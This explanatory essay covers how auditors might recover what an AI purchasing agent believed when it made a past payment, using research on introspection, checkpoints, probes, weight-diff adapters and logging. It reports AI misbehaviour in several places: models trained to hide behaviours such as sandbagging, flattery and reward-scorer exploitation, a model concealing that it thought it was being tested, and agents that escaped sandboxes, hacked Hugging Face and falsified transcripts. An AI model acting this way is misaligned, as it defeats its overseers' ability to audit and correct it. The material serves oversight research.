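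That experiment compared different people, but Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested whether people misremember their own estimates. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, most people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. About two-thirds showed this pattern after a couple of weeks, and more than four-fifths after several months.

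In a 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias had a moderate average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites studies in which the bias persisted even when researchers told people to overcome it or rewarded them for successfully pretending not to know.

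### Hindsight in language models

Language models pick up hindsight during training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that training data often contains both the original news of an event and later articles about what followed. A model that learns about a company's loan announcement may also learn that the company's share price then rose.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites two studies that found hindsight effects in models. In one, which repeated an experiment on legal responsibility, the effect was much larger in models than in people. In the other, models made different judgements when they saw a patient's complete clinical timeline.

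Nakayashiki's own experiment shows how hindsight can get into an agent's notes. In each of 256 invented tasks, one of two tools was clearly more reliable. A scripted agent used the better tool, which failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from the failure for future runs. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

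Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed little or none. Telling the models to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the overall rate to 7.5%.

This experiment measures later choices, not memories of earlier beliefs. But an agent often reconstructs its earlier beliefs from its notes. If the purchasing agent wrote "registry entries are unreliable" after 10 March, in a later session it could read an undated copy and conclude that it had known this when it paid.

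### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The auditor could tell the agent to answer as if it were still 5 March. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. Some questions had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers, while the rest had resolved after all the training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only information available before 1 January 2023.

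They graded each forecast with the Brier score,

*B* = (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on the old questions than on the new ones. Without it, they did much better on the old questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap and left 52%. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

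To check whether the new questions were simply harder, the researchers looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 compared with GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have known the answers to, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 compared with 0.21. This is good evidence that the remaining gap comes from knowledge of the answers, although it rests on one pair of models.

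Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the problem. Under the instruction, 98.8% of the traces from the three reasoning models didn't mention later events, yet these models had a bigger gap than the other six (0.097 compared with 0.067). An agent could likewise not mention the revocation and still give a lower probability that the supplier was sound than it would have given on 5 March.

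How well such instructions work depends on what the model has to ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gave three models an artificial knowledge cutoff and asked three types of question:

| Later knowledge to ignore | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The fact in question | Who is US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A word's newer meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
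| An event that caused the outcome | In what year will Tokyo hold the Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last example is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have expected the pandemic that delayed the Games. The models were better at leaving out a fact than at working out how their answer would have differed without it. The auditor's question "Was the certificate revoked?" is therefore easier than "How risky did this supplier look?", which requires the model to work out how its answer would have differed.

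Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve these results by having the model restate its cutoff in one sentence, then recall a few relevant facts with their dates. On the causal questions, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. The usual prompt to think step by step lowered it to 25.1%, possibly because it led the model to recall later events. These figures aren't comparable with the 19.2% above, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff and required the right answer, whereas the earlier test accepted any change of answer.

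They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set at or before the year of each event. The model knew all the dates, and the correct answer was always no. It answered no in 72.0% of cases with the basic instruction and 89.5% with the new prompts.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, reasoning models did far better than others on the causal questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time. These questions differ from forecasting, where reasoning models did poorly. A model can work out the expected year of the Olympics from the four-year cycle, but no such rule gives the probability that a candidate wins, so knowledge of the result can shift the model's estimate without appearing in its reasoning.

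### Asking a copy that doesn't know

A person can't consult an earlier self, but software can run a new copy of a model without the later information. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Each decision came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither.

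The researchers measured how far each answer was from the answer to the version without race and gender, in logits (log-odds). A shift of 3.85 logits would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
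| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full version, then a redacted one to answer instead | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from those it gave when it didn't have the information. The worst was a direct request for the answer it would have given without the information, which is the auditor's question. The instructions reduced the average difference between groups, so they could have looked helpful in a test of fairness alone. Even giving the model a redacted version to answer didn't help while the original remained in the context.

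Christian and Mazor then let the models send questions to a copy of themselves with an empty context. Race and gender can't influence the copy's answer if the question leaves them out. The models used this option only some of the time. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 35% of cases, and in 18% of those the pronouns in its question still revealed the person's gender. In a minority of cases, models overrode the copy's answer.

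The auditor's software, rather than the purchasing agent, should prepare the question. It would give a new copy of the model everything that was in the context on 5 March and nothing later. The ChronoMem results also favour this approach, since restoring an old memory worked far better than telling the model to go back. But if the firm has since fine-tuned the model on the revocation notice, restoring the old context isn't enough, because the new copy has the same updated weights.

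The copy's answer is a reconstruction. Because Smolin and Wilder's models gave different probabilities when run repeatedly on the same case, the auditor should ask many copies and report the range of answers.

### Words that the model didn't choose

In all these methods, a model works out what it would have believed. For it to read a past belief instead, an internal state from that time would have to still exist, and the model's report would have to depend on it. This is possible within a conversation, because the model keeps the keys and values it computed for earlier text and uses them when it writes its next answer.

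Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models make use of such states. The experiment has four steps:

1. The model reads an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting that hangs crookedly, and has to give the first word that comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
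3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually says it was an accident.
4. The researcher repeats the test but adds a pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it reads the sentence.

Lindsey found the pattern by recording the activations when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracting the average activations for other words. With the pattern added, the model more often said that it had meant to say "bread". It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

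The visible text is the same with and without the pattern, so the change in the answer must come from the activations. When Lindsey added the pattern only while the model read the follow-up question, it had no similar effect. The model therefore seems, at least in some cases, to compare the word with what it had earlier been about to output.

A model that only reread the conversation and judged whether "bread" was a likely reply would not behave this way, so the result is evidence that the model had access to a past internal state. But the experiment also shows how such a report can be wrong. The model did not intend to say "bread" until Lindsey planted the intention, and it then explained the choice as its own.

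The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and appeared only when Lindsey changed certain layers. Another test in the same study gives a clearer idea of reliability. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might insert a thought into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time, and it never reported one in 100 trials with no inserted thought. The 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a trial with the inserted concept "ocean" in which the model denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

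Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar mechanism in the open model Llama 3.1 70B. When a prompt says "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the model's choice of food is largely fixed before it writes its first word. The researchers sometimes started the answer with a different food, such as haggis, and then asked the model whether someone else had written the beginning. In five subject areas where the model usually reported the insertion, they replaced the keys and values for the user's prompt with those from a prompt that asked about haggis (or the equivalent in the other areas). Before the replacement, the probability that the model reported an inserted beginning was between 0.56 and 0.99, depending on the area. Afterward, it was below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth.

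The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore compares its answer with the stored intention when someone asks, rather than recalling a verdict it formed while writing. The experiment used only eight pairs of prompts, so it gives little evidence of how common this is. Newer models also miss many insertions. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of inserted answers that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms.

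All these tests concern a word, a topic or a simple preference from moments earlier in one conversation. A new session of the purchasing agent on 15 April has only its notes, so it cannot read its internal state from 5 March. The firm could recompute that state only if it had kept the same weights and the complete conversation, including the reasoning traces.

### What counts as introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results fall short of introspection, which they say requires two things. The model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. It must also represent its own states *as* states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large would be accurate but wouldn't involve any self-monitoring.

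Several earlier studies fail the first condition. In one, a model receives examples with labels derived from its own activations and has to predict the labels for new examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used only the input, and they predicted the labels as well as the model did.

They found the same in a study about beliefs. They gave models a false statement that contradicted the models' trained knowledge, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and asked each model to predict how strongly it represented each of the two claims internally. Llama 3 70B was right about the strength of the trained belief 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. The model's report therefore gave no more information than an outsider could have guessed from the two names.

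Lindsey's inserted thoughts meet the first condition, because the text doesn't reveal them. Singh and colleagues object that a model could notice something unusual without knowing what kind of thing it is. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In these trials, four open models often reported that their activations had been changed, even after being told how the two cases differ. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) similarly found that open models can detect an inserted thought without reliably identifying it, and that they make up common, concrete words instead.

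By contrast, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that detection works across varied prompts without false alarms and relies on more than one simple signal. Suppressing the model's tendency to refuse improved detection by about 50%, so ordinary tests may underestimate what models can do.

The objection about unusual states is weaker against the experiment with "bread". Adding the pattern made the model's state more unusual, but the model became less likely to say that something had gone wrong, so it must have been sensitive to whether the pattern matched the word.

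An auditor needs the report to depend reliably on what happened on 5 March. Whether the model represents its own states as states matters for theories of mind, but it matters little for an audit. Privileged access matters much more, because asking the agent adds nothing if anyone could get the same answer from the documents.

### Reporting what training has instilled

A model might also report on something that training put into its weights. The best evidence comes from experiments by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for invented characters, who cared about attributes such as price and noise to randomly chosen degrees. The training data showed the characters' choices without stating how much they cared about each attribute. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with their choices at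 about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. After the models practiced reporting such preferences accurately, the correlation rose to about 0.75 for choices that the practice hadn't covered.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed this ability through training. They taught the open model Qwen3-32B to choose for 100 characters, each with a hidden score for an option *x*:

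*U*(*x*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and *p*ᵢ is how much the character cares about it. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices already matched the hidden preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82. But its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. By a later checkpoint, its choices had improved a little, to 0.92, and its reports had jumped to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report.

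The model could act on what it had learned long before it could describe it. In the models that reported accurately, choosing and reporting relied more on the same components (a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others), which suggests that the reports came from the learned preferences. Smaller Qwen models learned the choices but never became good at describing them, and two sizes ended up with reports in the opposite direction to their choices.

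Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much less self-knowledge when they asked about ordinary behaviour. They ran nine behavioural tests on 12 model setups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back. The models had to predict how such rates would vary between situations.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
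|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better for predicting its behaviour than asking it about AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves were a better guide. The model also flattered itself, predicting rates of harmful behaviour that were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general. If the purchasing agent says that it would never pay without checking the certificate, the auditor should give that claim little weight.

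Showing models their own measured results from other situations helped more, and their predictions then correlated with their behaviour at 0.19. A different model that read the same records reached 0.28, so the improvement did not come from a model's special insight into its own behaviour.

These findings are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues. How much a character cares about noise affects every choice the model makes for that character, so the model can use that information while it writes its report. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations isn't represented at any one moment, so the model has no comparable information to use. A belief about one certificate is more like the preference than the rate. But Plunkett and colleagues tested preferences that the models still had when they reported them, whereas the auditor wants to know about a belief that the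 agent has since given up.

### After a change to the weights

If the firm updates the model's weights on 10 March, the model will also lose access to its earlier internal state, which the method that worked in Lindsey's experiment relied on. An engineer can load the conversation of 5 March into the updated model, but the model will compute new keys and values with its new weights, so its internal state will differ even though the text is the same.

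None of these studies directly tests whether a model can report a belief it held before a weight update. The closest evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved. As a result, Blandfort and Pawar write, each model "partly describes the model it used to be".

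However, the training data contained the earlier model's results, so this isn't memory of that model. A different model could presumably have learned the same description from the same data. Researchers have also trained adapters that help a model report what fine-tuning changed, but this requires extra training on examples of known changes.

A model might pass a direct test. Masks and learned prefixes can often restore a model's original answers after an edit, so information about an old belief sometimes remains in the weights. To pass, the model would need to use that information without outside help and recognize it as a former belief rather than just another possible answer.

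A direct test would be simple. Researchers could record a model's answers to several hundred questions, fine-tune it to change half of them, and then ask what it had answered before. They would need to ask a different model the same questions, to see how many of the earlier answers could be guessed. They would also need to include false beliefs that the training corrected, because if every change replaced a true answer with a false one, a model could do well on the changed questions by giving the true answer. They would grade the results against the answers recorded before training, which are also the evidence an auditor would most want.

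## Detecting changed beliefs from checkpoints and weight differences

If nobody recorded a model's answers before an update, the next best evidence is a saved copy of its weights. Suppose the purchasing firm has kept the checkpoint from each night's fine-tuning. On 15 April the auditor can ask both the 5 March checkpoint and the current model whether the supplier's certificate is valid. If the old model answers "valid" and the current one "revoked", training changed the answer on one of the 41 nights in between. The auditor can find that night in about six steps by repeatedly testing the checkpoint in the middle of the remaining range, as long as the answer changed only once.

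### Asking two checkpoints the same question

The wording of the question matters more than one might expect. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured whether models believed that various people, companies and objects exist. They had each model complete sentences such as "Is penicillin real or fictional? It is" and computed

*b* = *P*(real) / (*P*(real) + *P*(fictional)),

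adjusted for the length of the two completions and averaged over several wordings. They tried 15 wordings and had to reject eight, because the unmodified models' answers didn't separate real things from invented ones well enough. With one of the rejected wordings, "In truth, penicillin is", there was no separation at all.

Two ways of reading the answers can also give different results. In one group of modified models, the average belief score for real things was 51 percentage points higher than for famous fictional ones. The gap was 75 points when the same models wrote free replies and another model graded them. The auditor should therefore use the same method on both checkpoints, after testing it on facts that the old checkpoint certainly knew.

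A checkpoint also lacks the notes and documents that the agent had in its context. The auditor can add them back, which gives four useful combinations:

| Weights | Notes in the context | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | None | What training alone had taught the model by then |
| 5 March | Those of 5 March | What the agent probably believed when it paid |
| 15 April | Those of 5 March | Whether later training changed how the model reads the same notes |
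| 15 April | None | What training has taught the model by now |

If the old model has no view about the certificate without the notes but answers "valid" with them, the belief came from the notes, and comparing weights alone would not have detected it.

Comparing checkpoints reveals changes only in the beliefs someone thinks to ask about. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents featuring a fictional company. The model's belief in the company and its products rose from 25% to 95%, as intended. But the model also gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%. The documents had nothing to do with either, so someone auditing a purchasing agent, for example, would probably not ask the questions that reveal such changes.

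The training data alone wouldn't have been enough to predict this. When the researchers computed the update on an earlier version of the model and added it to the finished one, the same documents raised Harry Potter's score to only 25%.

Investigators sometimes have no access to the old model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found that they had succeeded in making small changes to roughly 7% of those it evaluated.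 With access to the model, the investigators could at least have tested whether its behaviour matched the transcripts.

### Probes, and why they go out of date

With both checkpoints, the auditor can also look at the models' activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a belief from them. To build one, researchers run the model on statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations *h* at one layer. The simplest kind of probe uses the difference between the two averages:

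*d* = mean(*h* for true statements) − mean(*h* for false statements), score = *d* · *h*.

A high score means the model's state resembles its state for true statements. The probe doesn't depend on the model's answers, so it could reveal a belief that the model doesn't express. Like any such tool, though, it may be detecting likelihood instead of truth.

Further training can move the activations while the probe stays fixed. Suppose true statements in the old model have activations at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and the probe classifies a statement as "true" if the first coordinate is above 0. Training then rotates both points by 60 degrees and shifts them by 0.8 along the first axis. True statements now score 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and false ones score −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the old probe classifies both as "true". If the old model treated "certificate valid" as true and the new model treats it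 as false, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the belief hadn't changed.

According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the accuracy of probes fitted to a model in training fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further steps. Correcting for rotation recovered about half of the loss, and a more general realignment restored the rest. The information was still in the model, but no longer where the old probe was reading.

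Other updates do less damage. Nutter and colleagues fitted probes to unmodified models, then applied them to the same models after training on the invented documents. They measured how often a probe ranked a statement about something real above one about something fictional; guessing would score 50%. The rate fell from 84% to 65% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 84% to 82% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

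Both results are hard to interpret. Qwen's answers had also changed, so the probe may have scored worse partly because it was correctly reading new beliefs. The gap between Llama's belief scores for real and fictional things shrank from 87 to 50 points, yet the old probe ranked the statements almost as well as before. Llama may have changed only its answers and still represented the difference internally. But a shift that affects all statements equally, like the 0.8 in the example, wouldn't change the ranking either.

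There is also evidence that probes often carry over. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a base model often worked on the version trained to follow instructions. Its own probes, which detect harmful requests, carried over to models that had learned from the outputs of other models. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a model will do on a task, rather than what it believes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, one kind of probe stayed at about 0.75 from an early checkpoint to the last, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

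An auditor who has both checkpoints can avoid most of this by fitting a new probe to each with the same statements. If the labelled statements are gone, the auditor has to carry a probe over from one model to the other. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tried this using only unlabelled, neutral text to match the models, and found that probes based on a simple difference of averages transferred best. Matching the two models' activations more closely didn't reliably make the probes work better. In either case, the auditor should first test the probe on facts that the update should not have changed, because a probe that fails on those can't be trusted on the certificate.

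### Training an adapter to describe an update

A probe, like a question, only tests for beliefs that the auditor has already thought of. The difference between two checkpoints has no such limit, because it contains everything that training changed. If θ₀ stands for the old weights, the new ones are

θ = θ₀ + τ,

where τ is the update. For a model the size of Qwen3-14B, τ can contain up to 14 billion numbers, which nobody can read directly. Since 2025, several teams have tried to train models to put it into words.

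Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning:

1. The researchers make thousands of copies of one model and train each on a single known change, which gives the weights θ₀ + τ₁, θ₀ + τ₂ and so on.
2. They pair each copy with a short description *y*ᵢ of its change.
3. They train one adapter *A* so that any copy with the adapter attached answers a fixed question *q* with the right description.
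4. They attach the adapter to a model with an update it has never seen, and ask the same question.

Step 3 minimizes

*L*(*A*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *q*; θ₀ + τᵢ + *A*).

The question and the adapter are the same for every copy, so only τᵢ can tell the model which description is right.

In one test, each update made the model bring up a certain topic, such as basketball, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. In the other, each update came from 100 invented news stories based on one headline, which the stories never stated. The adapter had to name the topic or the headline for 100 new updates of each kind, and another model graded the answers out of 5. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B:

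| Adapter | Hidden topics | Headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did very well on the kind of update it had trained on and failed on the other, so an auditor would have to know what kind of change to expect before choosing one. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 right in any of five models. They could describe what a model had learned to do, but not the condition that triggered it.

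### Introspection Adapters and false reports

In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues addressed this narrowness in *Introspection Adapters*. They used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, trained the adapter on up to eight varied categories of implanted behaviour, and added a second training stage that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The main test of the adapter was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or promoting a country's interests. The models had learned not to admit these behaviours. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

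The adapter also worked on some models very different from its training examples. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, and the method detected that they would comply with harmful requests in 57.8% of runs, though it never mentioned the cipher. Another model had 52 habits that all exploited flaws in the system that scored its answers. It reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never named their shared aim.

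False reports are the method's main weakness. Two test models came from an earlier experiment on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the answers from models that didn't sandbag. At those rates, if one model in ten sandbagged, fewer than one in five such reports would be true. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original model, which had no implanted behaviour, the model often described behaviours from the adapter's training data.

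A description alone is therefore not evidence that a belief changed. It can be a useful lead, though, because the auditor can turn it into a question and ask both checkpoints.

### Ordinary updates

In all these tests, the researchers chose a change, implanted it and checked whether the adapter could identify it. Most real updates serve some other purpose and change beliefs or behaviour as a side effect. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked for such side effects in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published on Hugging Face.

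They gave each model and its original 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, and scored how far the models complied. The adapter then had to report whether its model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The researchers also designed a new kind of adapter that processes the original model's computations separately from those the update adds. The table gives the share of correct answers for models that the adapters hadn't trained on:

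| Method | Familiar categories: Qwen3-14B | Familiar categories: Gemma 3 12B | New categories: Qwen3-14B | New categories: Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no adapter | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

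The new adapter beat the best constant guess by about seven or eight points in three of the four columns and by less than one in the last. On a measure that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones, the probe did better than the new adapter on familiar categories. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were used for testing. Adapters can evidently detect something about ordinary updates, but much less than the results on implanted behaviours suggest.

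The purchasing firm's nightly update would probably be harder still, because it would contain many unrelated facts from one day's notes. Most of the updates in these studies either taught one thing or shifted a broad tendency, such as refusing harmful requests.

### Imprint Reader

The most demanding test so far covers factual beliefs. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a whole model, instead of an adapter, to describe updates. They temporarily add an update to this model, the Reader, and prompt it with something like "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced", which gives no hint about the subject. They trained the Reader on 8,592 updates that each taught Qwen3-14B one fact and 8,592 that each taught it one behaviour.

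Chen and colleagues then tested the Reader on 100 new updates of each kind and let it write 100 descriptions of each update. They counted an update as a success if at least one description was complete and correct. The Reader succeeded on 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours.

An auditor would do even worse than these figures indicate, because nothing marks which of the 100 descriptions is correct. The results differ sharply from those of the headline test, but Goel and colleagues used a narrower kind of content, many more training texts per update and a more lenient scale.

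To discourage false reports, a quarter of the Reader's training examples contained either no update or random noise, and the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. The Reader quickly learned to give this answer during training. However, Chen and colleagues don't report how often the finished Reader falsely reports a change, so nobody can compare its rate of false reports with that of Introspection Adapters.

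The Reader did better when it was given the correct description and only had to judge how probable each token was. The probability was on average about 13% higher per token with the matching update than with one that had taught something else. Over a description of 20 tokens, that makes the whole text about 12 times as probable. An auditor could use this to compare "the certificate is valid" with "the certificate is revoked" as descriptions of one night's update. But the auditor would have to suggest the candidates, which reading the update was meant to make unnecessary.

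### Whether a description can recover the earlier belief

None of these methods is designed to report what a model believed before an update. The descriptions used in training name only the new topic, headline or behaviour. Chen and colleagues selected facts that the original model had failed to answer correctly. That model may have had false beliefs about many of them, but the Reader was trained only to state the new fact. After the update of 10 March, a perfect reader of this kind would report "learned that the certificate was revoked", and the auditor would not know whether the model had previously believed it was valid or had no view.

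Yoshida and colleagues come closest. For a second test, they trained adapters to write reports comparing a model's answers with those of the original model. Models wrote much better reports with an adapter than without one. However, the reports cover how models respond to harmful requests, not what they believe.

The update may well contain information about the earlier belief. In the earlier example with two suppliers, an edit to "revoked" left the same final weights whether the model had started from "valid" or from no view, but the update was −2 in the first case (from 1 to −1) and −1 in the second (from 0 to −1). Researchers could train a reader to name the old answer, using updates that replace one known answer with another. They would need to check how often another model could guess the old answer from the new one alone, because "valid" is an easy guess if the new answer is "revoked".

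This may be difficult. The adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained was much better at describing behaviours introduced by a later update than behaviours the original model had before the adapter was trained. It reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they came from an update, compared with 8% and 10% when the original model already had them.

Even a successful reader would rarely be the best source for the old belief, because anyone who has τ can subtract it from the new weights and question the old model directly, as with a saved edit. Descriptions are most useful for deciding what to ask. For example, a description that mentioned fictional companies could have led an auditor to test the model on the Tyrell Corporation.

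### Tools that turn activations into text

AI companies already use related tools that describe a model's activations instead of its updates. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a short text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain, although the training doesn't directly reward texts for being faithful. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in what it wrote.

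This is closer to what the auditor wants to know about 5 March, because activations reflect the notes in the context as well as the weights. An engineer could load the old checkpoint and the logged text, run the model up to the payment and read a description of the model's state. The tool starts as a copy of one model, so it may go out of date, as probes do. The firm should therefore keep the version that matches each checkpoint.

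Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work that can improve safety within about 18 months, including investigations of what a model was "thinking" when it did something unwanted. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors on its deployed models, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

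A monitor like this could also help a later audit. If it had described the purchasing agent's state on 5 March and the firm had saved the description, the auditor would have a record from the time of the payment, though the record might contain the monitor's mistakes.

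## What auditors need to have preserved

Many methods for recovering a past belief are meant to make up for evidence that existed on 5 March but that nobody kept. Keeping it would have been fairly easy. When the purchasing agent paid, its software already had the registry text, the memory entries and the name of the model, and only had to save them somewhere the agent couldn't change them.

### The minimum record for one payment

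For the payment of 5 March, the auditor needs seven things:

| What to keep | Question it answers | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Which system held the belief? | An engineer may question a model that never made the payment |
| Settings | How was the model running? | A replay may differ only because the settings do |
| Full input | What had the agent read when it paid? | Nobody can tell whether a warning or a rule about rechecking was in the context |
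| Memory entries retrieved, with transaction times | Which stored claims did it read, and how long had the memory held them? | The auditor knows what the memory contained but not what reached the model |
| Reasoning trace | What reasons did the agent write before it paid? | Only explanations from after the event remain |
| Action and its result | What did the agent do? | Nothing connects the belief to a payment |
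| Later corrections | When did the agent learn that it was wrong? | An honest mistake can look like a knowing one |

The log has to include the exact model version. Providers often offer a short name that always points to their newest release, and that name alone doesn't identify the weights. If the firm trains its own adapter each night, the log also has to include the adapter's version.

The full input is everything the model read, including its standing instructions, tool descriptions and any summary left by compaction. A log that keeps only the user's message might contain "pay the outstanding invoices" but nothing about the certificate.

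Auditors also need a separate list of the retrieved entries, with each entry's identifier and transaction time. The entries are part of that input, but the words "certificate valid" in a prompt don't show which entry they came from or when it entered the memory. With the identifier and transaction time, the auditor can look up the entry's history in a bi-temporal store. The auditor can also find entries that the agent had but didn't retrieve, such as a note that the registry might be out of date.

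If the provider encrypts reasoning traces, the firm should save both the encrypted trace and the readable summary. Corrections should be separate, dated entries that link back to the payment and leave its record unchanged.

The software should save all this before it sends the payment and add the bank's confirmation afterwards. If it waits until the payment has gone through, a crash before it saves leaves a payment with no record of the reasons for it.

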